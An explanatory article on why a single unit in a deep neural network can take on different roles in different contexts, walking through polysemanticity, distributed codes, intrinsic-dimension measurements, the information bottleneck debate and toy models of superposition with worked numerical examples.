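# Why one unit in a deep network can play different roles in different contexts

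## What a unit is and what it means for it to have a role

A unit in a deep neural network is a formula that turns a list of numbers into a single number, and the formula stays the same once training ends. Yet people who inspect units often report that one unit does different jobs on different inputs. The best-known example is a unit in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

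Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain the behaviour of deep networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, from their internal computations. The field began by studying single units. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) recounts how observations like the cat-and-car unit then led much of the field to look for other things to study.

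### The formula

A deep network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer is a set of units, and each unit (most authors say "neuron") computes its number from the numbers in the layer before. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example. Three numbers arrive from the previous layer: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The unit has three weights, which are numbers that training has set: 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each incoming number by its weight gives 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, and these add up to 0.666. The unit then applies a nonlinear function, in this case ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is 0.666. In general:

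h = ReLU(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, w is the list of weights, and w · x is the sum of the products. The bias b is a constant that training also sets; the example leaves it out. The result h is the unit's activation on that input. Another unit in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum for the same three numbers is −3.018, so its activation is zero and it is inactive.

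Very different inputs can produce the same activation. If the incoming numbers are 1.96, 0 and 0, the first unit's activation is again 0.666, so the two inputs can't be told apart from that number alone. Other units in the layer may differ, though. A third unit, with weights −1.22, −0.03 and 3.05, has an activation of 1.57 on the original input and zero on the new one. Later layers receive both units' activations, so they can treat the same 0.666 differently in the two cases.

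In convolutional networks, which process images, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image and produces a map of activations. Feucht and Bau mention that researchers disagree somewhat over terms, and that some call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" only for one position in it.

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, and their units sit in a particular place. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer maintains a vector of fixed width called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel: every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") then works on each token's vector separately. If r is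 that vector, the MLP layer adds to it

Δr = W₂ σ(W₁r + b₁) + b₂

where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each row of the matrix W₁, with its entry in b₁, supplies the weights and bias of one unit. There are usually many more units than there are numbers in the stream. Each column of W₂ belongs to one unit as well, and it holds the vector which that unit adds to the stream. Writing h₁, h₂ and so on for the activations and v₁, v₂ and so on for the columns, the same formula becomes

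Δr = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + b₂

So a unit adds its activation times one fixed vector, which is how Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it. (Many recent models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums together and can have negative activations.)

A unit's input weights and output vector are fixed, so differences in its role could come from the incoming vector or from what later layers do with the unit's contribution. The incoming vector varies with context because attention has already mixed in information from the rest of the text.

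### Two sides of a role

A unit's role includes both what makes it activate and how its activation changes the network's output. When researchers say that a unit "detects snow" or "stands for snow", they may mean either that snow makes the unit activate or that its activation changes the output in a way related to snow.

Most early work studied which inputs activate a unit. Feucht and Bau trace one method to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed adjusting an image step by step until a chosen unit's activation was as high as possible. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, the images for units in early layers showed lines and curves in particular positions, and those for units in late layers showed entire digits. A later project found the regions of real photographs where each unit of a scene classifier activated most strongly, and compared those regions with a separate network's labels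 for them. Some units matched planes, and others matched heads or fur.

To examine the output side, researchers have to intervene, usually by ablation, which means switching a unit off or fixing its value and watching what changes. Switching off one unit that matched snow reduced the classifier's accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%, so the unit's effect on the output was consistent with what it responded to.

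A unit's role can look different depending on whether we describe it by what activates it or by what it does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in layer 28 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts. One concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The unit looks varied when judged by the texts that activate it, but uniform when judged by the word it promotes. An automated description of when it activates does not mention John at all.

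Activating the same units can also have different effects in different contexts. Feucht and Bau describe units in an image-generating network that are related to doors. When researchers activated these units at a spot where a door would make sense, the network drew an extra door. When they activated them in the sky, no door appeared. Knowing what a unit responds to is therefore not enough to predict what activating it will do.

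For this reason, Tigges and colleagues mainly study a unit's computational function, tracing which earlier units drive it and how later units use its output. They treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. Many other studies do the reverse, which accounts for part of the disagreement over how many roles a unit has.

### Features, and what "polysemantic" means

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* calls a unit monosemantic if a single feature determines whether it activates strongly, and polysemantic if several features can do so. Its example of a polysemantic unit is one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. *Curve Detectors* argues that a family of units in the image model InceptionV1 is monosemantic. It reports that these units respond to curves and have no meaningful secondary function, or at most a rare one. They also activate weakly for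 edges and angles, but the article considers this a natural by-product of how the network detects curves.

Both terms depend on the word "feature", and authors disagree on what a feature is. In machine learning, the word often means an input variable, such as a person's height. In interpretability, it usually means a property of the input that the network represents and uses. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network handles it. In the simplest case, the structure is a direction, meaning a fixed proportion among the activations of several units. They deliberately leave the structure's exact mathematical form open and allow for concepts that have no natural description in human language. They also mention work arguing that features may not exist as separate objects inside the network.

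Their definition of polysemanticity is stricter than the plain one. A unit must activate strongly for two distinct concepts, and intervening on those activations must affect the network's behaviour for both.

Even under the strict definition, someone has to decide what counts as one concept. The John unit could be said to represent one concept (a name) or two (a piece of software and an evangelist). Feucht and Bau discuss a similar case from research on language models, in which a small model might have a single unit for text in capitals, while a large one has separate units for acronyms, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. The small model's unit is monosemantic if the concept is capital letters, but not if one starts from the large model's list. Tigges and colleagues note more generally that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once one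 understands the computation they support. The number of polysemantic units in a network therefore depends on both the network and the observer's categories.

### Local and distributed codes

The idea that one unit might help represent many things is much older than today's networks. In a local code, each object has its own unit. Geoffrey Hinton described the alternative, a distributed representation, in the 1980s. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, quotes his definition, in which each unit stands for a set of items and the active units together encode a particular item as the intersection of their sets.

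A local code needs four units to represent a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. A distributed code can represent them with two units, in more than one way.

| Object | Local code, four units | Distributed code A, two units | Distributed code B, two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 1 |
| Red square | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 0 |
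| Blue square | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 1 0 |

In code A, one unit is active for red objects and the other for circles, so both are active for the red circle. Neither is active for the blue square, so inactivity also carries information. Each unit responds to two objects but has a simple description. In code B, the first unit is active for the red circle and the blue square, which share neither colour nor shape. Both codes are distributed and give each of the four objects a different pattern of activity, but only code B contains a unit that an observer would call polysemantic. So finding that a network uses a distributed code does not show that its units respond to unrelated things.

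The saving grows quickly with the number of units. Ten units that are either on or off can represent only ten objects if each object has its own unit, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. However, these patterns can be ambiguous when two objects are present at once. In code A, a red square and a blue circle together switch on both units, and so does a red circle alone. The local code avoids this ambiguity because each object has its own unit.

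Duede warns against reading too much into Hinton's definition. Treating each unit as standing for a set of items assumes that single units have contents one could specify, which is what is in question. He also considers a stronger reading, on which every unit helps represent everything. If a real network worked that way, we would have no reason to expect an individual unit to have a meaning of its own.

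### One output or the whole network

The word "local" has a second, unrelated use in this field. A local explanation accounts for one output, for example why a classifier labelled a particular photograph "eagle". One common method marks the regions of the picture that most influenced the answer, such as the beak and the eyes. Duede objects that such results do not give an understanding of how the network relates inputs to outputs in general. A global interpretation would give that understanding, because it accounts for what the network does on all inputs.

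Much current research falls between these two. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that traces how a network arrived at its answer to a single query from work that looks for the parts behind a capability, which researchers test on a whole set of queries. Both identify a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that together produce some behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit of about a hundred MLP units was enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. This result covers one skill and leaves open what else those units do.

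A unit with several roles poses little difficulty for a local explanation, which only has to describe the unit's role on the input being explained. A global interpretation has to describe all of the roles and give a rule for when each applies.

### Why researchers look at units, and four views of what they find

Units are parts of the network itself, although one can describe a layer's activations along many different sets of axes. In the residual stream, Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out particular axes, so one could rotate them all without changing the computation. In the hidden part of an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so a rotation would change the result. The units' axes are therefore special to the computation, whether or not people can interpret them.

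Units are also convenient to study because researchers can list every unit in a network, record when it activates and switch it off, without first training anything else. The main alternative, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Arora and colleagues report that MLP units give an equally sparse description without that extra training.

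None of this guarantees that a unit will match a concept. Anthropic (2022) observed that some units do, though this seemed rare in large language models, and that it would be very convenient if all of them did. There are four main, partly compatible views of why units often don't. The first is superposition, in which a network has more features than units, so features have to share units. The second is that units can mix features even without a shortage of units, in ways described in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum. The third is that a unit's job on a given input depends on which other units are active at the same time. The fourth is Cammarata's argument, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most units have one main job and that observers have misread its offshoots as unrelated jobs.

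## How successive layers compress and combine their input

All four views start from the fact that a layer combines numbers that were separate in the previous layer. As in the 0.666 example, two inputs can produce the same activation in one unit but different activations in another. If every unit in a layer has the same activation on both inputs, anything computed from that layer will also be the same for both.

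### How a layer merges inputs

A layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Suppose that three numbers arrive, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and that the layer has two units:

h₁ = x₁ + x₃

h₂ = x₂ + x₃

If each incoming number is either 0 or 1, there are eight possible inputs. ReLU makes no difference here, because no sum is negative.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
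| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

The inputs (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) both give (1, 1), so the layer has permanently merged them. The matrix maps their difference, (1, 1, −1), to zero because the 1 and the −1 cancel in each sum. A matrix's null space is the set of all differences it maps to zero. Its dimension is the number of input values minus the number of independent rows in the matrix, so a matrix with fewer output values than input values always removes at least one direction.

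In this example, the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). Only one pair of the eight inputs differs by such a multiple, so each of the other six inputs produces unique activations. The amount of information lost to a null space in practice therefore depends on which inputs the network receives.

ReLU merges inputs differently, by turning every negative sum into zero, so sums of −3.018 and −0.1 give the same output. A second unit with the opposite weights and bias would preserve the difference, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) for any number z, but this takes two units for each number.

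Pooling, which is common in image networks, replaces the activations in a small patch with a single number. Given 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, max pooling keeps 0.9 and average pooling gives 0.375. Either way, the result no longer shows where in the patch the strongest activation was. This can be useful for recognizing digits, since a small shift in position doesn't change which digit it is.

Many losses of information are only approximate. A matrix can shrink a difference between two inputs to a thousandth of its size without removing it, and a later layer could in principle enlarge it again. Whether the difference counts as surviving depends on the precision of the measurement, and this affects both measurements described below.

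### How one unit gets two roles

Now suppose only one of the three inputs is active at a time. The input (1, 1, 0) then never occurs, so the merger loses no information. The three remaining patterns are (1, 0) for x₁, (0, 1) for x₂ and (1, 1) for x₃.

The activation of h₁ is ambiguous on its own because it is 1 for both x₁ and x₃. The value of h₂ supplies the context that resolves the ambiguity. h₁ stands for x₁ when h₂ is 0 and for x₃ when h₂ is 1.

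The next layer can separate the inputs again with three units:

- ReLU(h₁ − h₂), which is active only for x₁
- ReLU(h₂ − h₁), which is active only for x₂
- ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is active only for x₃

This gives h₁ two roles on the output side as well. Its activation switches on the x₁ unit if h₂ is 0, and the x₃ unit if h₂ is 1. The formula for h₁ and the weights that connect it to the next layer are the same in both cases.

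The arrangement fails when x₁ and x₂ are active together. Both of their units in the next layer are then inactive, and the x₃ unit is active even though x₃ is absent. The arrangement therefore works only to the extent that inputs are sparse. According to the superposition view, large networks use this kind of arrangement on a large scale to represent more features than they have dimensions.

### Layers do not form a steady funnel

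Some image classifiers narrow overall, from many pixels to a few scores, but not at every layer. *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning* (Ho, 2022) studies a small network that maps the 1,024 pixels of a handwritten digit to ten scores. The network's layer settings imply that the first convolution widens the 1,024 pixels to 4,704 activations. Pooling reduces these to 1,176, and a second convolution raises the number to 1,600. The width then falls through 400, 120 and 84 to 10.

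The design fixes these widths before training starts. Training changes how well each layer separates the ten digits. Ho measured this by checking how often an image's nearest neighbour in a layer belonged to a different digit. This error rate generally fell from one layer to the next. Early training lowered it most in the final layers and hardly changed it in the convolution and pooling layers. A layer's width is therefore a poor guide to how much that layer separates the digits.

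Transformers are even less like a funnel, because the residual stream has the same width throughout. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives this width as 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each MLP layer in this model has 14,336 units, so it expands the vector to three and a half times its width before bringing it back to 4,096.

The expansion does not have to merge different inputs, because its matrix has more outputs than inputs. But the contraction's null space has at least 14,336 − 4,096 = 10,240 dimensions, so many different patterns of unit activity would add exactly the same vector to the stream.

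Merging also has milder consequences in a transformer, because an MLP layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. If two stream vectors, r and s, produce identical activations in an MLP layer, the layer adds the same vector to both, so they still differ by r − s. A layer can remove a difference only if some of its units respond to that difference and their outputs cancel it. In a plain network, by contrast, the units of each layer must together carry everything the final answer depends on.

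### Measuring how many ways a layer varies

The activations in a layer can vary in fewer independent ways than the layer has units. For example, photographs of a cup at different angles on a turntable, all taken in the same light, differ in thousands of pixels, but those pixels all depend on a single number, the angle of the cup. The set of photographs therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one and forms a curve in the space of all possible images.

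Researchers have to estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations from examples. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues did this with a method called TwoNN in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019). TwoNN treats each image's activations in a layer as a point and measures the distances from that point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as r to the power d. When d is large, a slightly bigger radius includes many more points, so the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first.

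If the density of points is even locally, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows the distribution dμ^−(d+1). The value of d that best fits N points is then

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

An average ln μ of 0.1 means ten dimensions, for example, and an average of 0.01 means a hundred.

Ansuini and colleagues applied the method to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 500 images from each of the seven largest categories. In two standard families of networks, VGG and ResNet, the estimated number of dimensions rose to between 100 and 120 about 20–40% of the way through the network and then fell. Using about 2,000 images from all categories, they estimated roughly 12 to 25 dimensions in the last hidden layer across the 14 networks, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with fewer dimensions in this layer also made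 fewer mistakes on new images, with a correlation of 0.94.

Some of their comparisons suggest that learning produces this pattern. In a VGG network with random weights, the estimate stayed almost flat from layer to layer. A small network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels could memorise the labels but learned nothing that carried over to new images, and its estimate grew considerably in the second half of the network. Layer width does not explain the pattern, since the estimate in a trained VGG network was still rising after the layers had started to narrow.

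These estimates are much lower than the number of linear directions the activations occupy. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it took about 200 directions to account for 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18. The points seem to lie on a curved surface that has few dimensions locally but bends through many directions overall. Researchers who look for features as linear directions may therefore need far more directions than the intrinsic dimension.

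Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar rise and fall in dimension using two estimators, one based on distances between nearest neighbours and the other on longer distances measured along a network of neighbouring points. They tested a classifier of small clothing images, which had a 784-pixel input and layers that shrank from 25,088 units to 10, and a ResNet trained on small photographs in ten classes. In both networks the dimension was on the order of ten, compared with thousands of units per layer.

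Doubling the number of units in each layer of the clothing classifier barely changed the dimension. The number of units therefore probably does not determine how many ways a layer varies.

One proposed explanation for the compression is random noise in the weights during training. Networks usually learn from a small random batch of examples at a time, which makes their weights fluctuate. If the output weights fluctuate with variance σ², the expected error increases by σ² times the sum of the squared activations. Training therefore shrinks activity in directions that don't affect the answer, because it adds to the error without any benefit. Activity in directions that help to separate the classes can remain. The derivation covers a two-layer network and treats the fluctuations as independent noise, but injecting noise into the weights of a seven-layer network during training also strengthened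 the compression.

### The same measurements in transformers

Intrinsic dimension also rises and falls across the layers of transformers, where the residual stream has the same width at every layer. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, used TwoNN to estimate intrinsic dimension in models trained on protein sequences and on images. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sequence to get one point per protein or image.

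In the protein models, which had 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32. It then dropped to a long plateau between 5 and 7 before rising again near the output. The image models had peaks of 25, 28 and 32 and a low point of about 22, and the two larger ones had a second, shallower peak. The final rise in the protein models makes sense because their task is to fill in missing parts of the input, so they must keep more information than a category label requires.

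In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia, each with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. At each layer, they collected the last token's vector from every 20-token passage in sets of 10,000 passages. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of these vectors with GRIDE, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours so that researchers can check whether the estimate depends on scale.

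The estimates were again on the order of ten. In four of the models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the researchers shuffled the words, the estimate stayed low in every layer, so the peak depends on the order of the words as well as on the model's construction.

Small classifiers called probes, trained to read particular facts from each layer, became worse at recovering the length of the sentence around the start of the peak. Their accuracy at judging whether a sentence was grammatical and coherent was at or near its highest within the peak. This fits the idea that the layers discard some surface details and make other properties easier to use, while the width of the layers stays constant.

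The probe's accuracy at identifying which words were in the sentence fell and then partly recovered after the peak. The later layers cannot have recreated information that no longer existed anywhere. They may have fetched it again from other tokens through attention, or it may have remained in a form the probe could not read. A drop in a probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network has merged those inputs.

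The two studies differ on where the most meaningful representations occur. Valeriani and colleagues found them where the intrinsic dimension was low, after the first peak, while Cheng and colleagues found them at the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that method may partly explain the difference, since one study averaged over tokens and the other used only the last token. For now, a layer's intrinsic dimension is not a reliable sign of how abstract its features are.

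### Does the dimension really rise?

The rise in dimension in early layers poses a theoretical problem. A function of the incoming activations can merge inputs, but it is hard to see how it could give them new independent ways to vary. Schulte and Rügamer made this objection precise by noting that almost all the components of these networks are Lipschitz functions, meaning each can increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can bend a curve or squash it to a point but can't turn it into a surface, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

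For language models, the theoretical dimension is zero. There are finitely many tokens, so there are finitely many inputs of any given length, and each input produces an isolated point. The estimates above must therefore be measuring something other than the dimension of this set of points.

Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the resulting points moved apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. This pushes the ratios between those distances towards one, so the estimators give a higher dimension. The estimates closely followed an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread across straight directions. They interpret the early rise in estimated dimension as variance spreading over more directions, and the later fall as variance concentrating in fewer.

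An earlier experiment by Ansuini and colleagues fits this account well. They added a random brightness shift to each image in a set of handwritten digits. Although the images could now vary in one more way, the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3, because brightness dominated the distances between images. In a network trained on the altered digits, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers, which did not happen with the original digits, presumably because the first layers damped the brightness and exposed the other differences. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the general effect, in which stretching a set of points far enough along one coordinate reduces its measured dimension to one.

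Much of the evidence is still useful under this reinterpretation. Shuffled text still produces a different pattern from ordinary text, and training still changes the pattern in a consistent way. But the figures are best read as rough indications of how many directions matter at a given scale. They also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, and Ansuini and colleagues treated values above about 20 as lower bounds.

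### The information bottleneck dispute

Intrinsic dimension doesn't show whether the differences a layer discards were useful. Some research based on information theory tries to address this directly. Its basic quantity is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another.

If the eight inputs in the table are equally likely, identifying one of them takes 3 bits. The activations h₁ and h₂ provide 2.75 of these, because a quarter of the time they equal (1, 1), which two inputs share, leaving one bit undecided. This merger is harmless if the network's task is to tell whether anything is active, but harmful if the task is to tell whether x₃ is active, because the activations then provide only 0.75 bits of the one-bit answer.

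Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that deep networks should learn to discard what is irrelevant to the answer and keep the rest. If X is the input, Y the correct answer and T a layer's activations, the ideal layer minimises

I(X; T) − βI(T; Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets how much the answer counts relative to compression. They pointed out that in a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, information about Y that one layer loses can't reappear in a later one. This follows from a standard theorem.

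Their argument for compression is based on the limited number of training examples. With n examples, the error in estimating how much a layer reveals about the answer has an upper bound proportional to K/√n, where K is the number of distinct representations the layer uses. Merging more inputs into the same representation makes K smaller, so what the layer learns from the examples is more likely to hold for new ones. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs outside the training set.

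According to Ansuini and colleagues, *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) claims that the final phase of training compresses information about the input, and that deeper layers compress it more.

Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replied that this compression phase depended on the network's nonlinear function. It appeared with tanh, which levels off at both ends, but generally not with ReLU. They also found networks that generalised well without compressing, and concluded that there was no evident causal link between compression and generalisation.

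Goldfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, questioned what the mutual information measurements meant. A network without random noise gives each input one fixed set of activations, which identifies the input completely unless another input produces exactly the same activations. Moving the activations of different inputs closer together therefore does not change the mutual information, as long as they stay distinct. For continuous inputs, the mutual information is typically infinite.

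Earlier studies obtained changing values for the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations by sorting the activations into bins. Two inputs count as merged when their activations fall into the same bins, so the apparent loss of information reflects activations gathering into clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the networks, which makes the mutual information meaningful, and observed compression in some cases. They traced it to the clustering of inputs from the same class.

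The theorem about lost information is not in dispute, and there is good evidence that trained classifiers bring inputs of the same class closer together. The stronger claim, that networks generalise because they discard information about the input late in training, remains unproven as a general rule. In *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv (2022) still listed the 2017 manuscript as not yet published in a peer-reviewed venue.

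### What compression leaves open

A low intrinsic dimension doesn't show that a layer has enough units for each feature to have its own, because intrinsic dimension doesn't count features. A layer with 4,096 units could vary in only a few dozen ways and still represent more features than it has units.

In the two-unit example, suppose only one input is active at a time, at any strength between 0 and 1. The activations then lie on three line segments, one for each input. At nearly every point only the strength can vary, so the intrinsic dimension is one, even though there are three features and two units. Similarly, if a network had 10,000 features and ten were active on any given input, the dimension could be about ten.

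Spare units in a layer do not necessarily represent separate features. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, reports that when the last hidden layer of an image classifier is wide enough, its units tend to split into groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. A large enough random selection of these units could classify the training images without error. This redundancy appeared only in networks that reached zero training error and were trained with regularisation, a penalty or constraint that discourages overfitting.

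Compression determines which distinctions between inputs are kept, but a layer can spread them over its units in many ways. When only one input is active at a time, h₁ and h₂ keep all three inputs distinct, and each unit responds to two of them. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + 2h₂ would preserve the same information, but each unit would then respond to all three inputs. The three units in the next layer also preserve this information, and each responds to only one input.

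## The view that units are shared because a network has more features than units

In the three-input example, two units kept three features apart by each responding to two of them. This is an example of superposition, which means representing more features than a layer has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, large networks do this throughout, because text and images have far more useful properties than a network has units to represent them.

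If two features have overlapping directions, the presence of one causes a false signal, called interference, in the readout of the other. According to the hypothesis, interference is usually a small problem because most features are rare, so two overlapping features are seldom present together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough for them to inspect every weight.

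### A network that has to compress

Their basic model receives a list of n numbers, x, and treats each number as the strength of one feature. It compresses the list into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The readout for feature i multiplies the strength of every feature j by the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ, sums the results, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Perpendicular directions have an overlap of zero, so they don't interfere.

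Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how much errors in recovering it count. The sparsity S is the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. When a feature is present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 1.

With five features of different importance and m = 2, what the model stored depended on the sparsity S. When every feature was always present, the model gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

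### Why rare features can share

The simplest case has two equally important features and a single hidden number. The network can use this number for the first feature and always guess the second feature's average. If p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is present, the expected error is the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store the two features in opposite directions:

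h = x₁ − x₂, x₁′ = ReLU(h), x₂′ = ReLU(−h)

This recovers either feature perfectly if the other is absent. If both are present, each readout is too low by the smaller of the two strengths, and the expected error is p²/3.

As features become rarer, the error from dropping one shrinks roughly in proportion to p, while the error from sharing shrinks with p². Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. A later replication, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), found that superposition began when p fell to about 59% (1/(1 − S) ≈ 1.7), close to the calculated value. Arrangements denser than opposite pairs appeared when p fell to about 25% (1/(1 − S) ≈ 4).

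Sharing is less useful when one feature is more important than the other. At p = 10%, the opposite pair is still better than dropping a feature unless one feature is more than 17.5 times as important as the other. At p = 50%, the limit is 1.5 times. Each arrangement has a smooth error curve, and the best solution switches abruptly where two curves cross. Elhage and colleagues observed these switches in trained networks as well as in their calculations.

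Without the nonlinear ReLU function, the same model never represented more features than it had dimensions, because interference in either direction added to the loss. ReLU turns negative readouts into zero, so negative interference does no harm when only one feature is present. This explains why opposite pairs are the first kind of sharing to appear.

With more features, the models produced a variety of geometric figures. The researchers trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupied:

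Dᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The denominator grows as other features overlap with feature i. The fractions clustered at a few values instead of falling smoothly as sparsity increased.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

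Opposite pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these geometric arrangements were partly peculiar to the toy model, and expected superposition to carry over to real networks more reliably than the geometry.

### The pentagon in numbers

In a pentagon, five directions of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have an overlap of cos 72° = 0.309, and the others have an overlap of cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 cancels the interference between neighbours, and ReLU removes the negative interference.

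| Features present at full strength | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only feature 1 is present, its readout is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 and the others are zero. If features 1 and 3 are present together, each has a readout of 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU sets to zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so its readout after the bias is 0.309 even though it is absent.

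Trained models partly correct for the low readout of 0.691 by lengthening the directions. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a single feature at full strength has a readout of exactly 1. However, the false readout of feature 2 in the last row would rise to 0.447.

Such errors become rare as features become sparser. If each of the five features is present 10% of the time, two or more are present on about 8% of inputs. If each is present 1% of the time, this falls to about 0.1%, and 98% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one.

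Here too, context resolves the ambiguity, because the value of h₂ shows which feature a given value of h₁ reflects. If feature 1 points along the first axis, h₁ is 0.309 when either feature 2 or feature 5 is present alone, but h₂ is 0.951 for feature 2 and −0.951 for feature 5.

Features 1 and 2 don't disturb each other when they occur together, because they are neighbours. In separate experiments, Elhage and colleagues made some features always appear together. The models represented these features in perpendicular directions when there was room, and side by side otherwise. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions. If real networks behave similarly, features that share a dimension should tend to occur in different situations, as cat faces and car fronts mostly do.

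### Why so many directions fit

Five directions in two dimensions overlap heavily, but spaces with more dimensions can fit many more directions with little overlap. A space with m dimensions has at most m directions that are all exactly perpendicular, while the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m.

The overlap of two random directions is a sum of m small products. About half are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel and leave an overlap of around 1/√m, or about 0.016 in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. The probability that the overlap exceeds some limit ε in size is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). One can therefore pick about e^(mε²/4) directions at random before expecting even one pair to exceed the limit. For 4,096 dimensions, this gives about 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1, and more than 10¹⁷ with overlaps below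 0.2.

A network could not use all of these directions freely, because interference between features adds up. If k features with random directions in m dimensions are present at full strength, the false signal in another feature's readout is typically around √(k/m). In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.05 for ten features and about 0.31 for 400.

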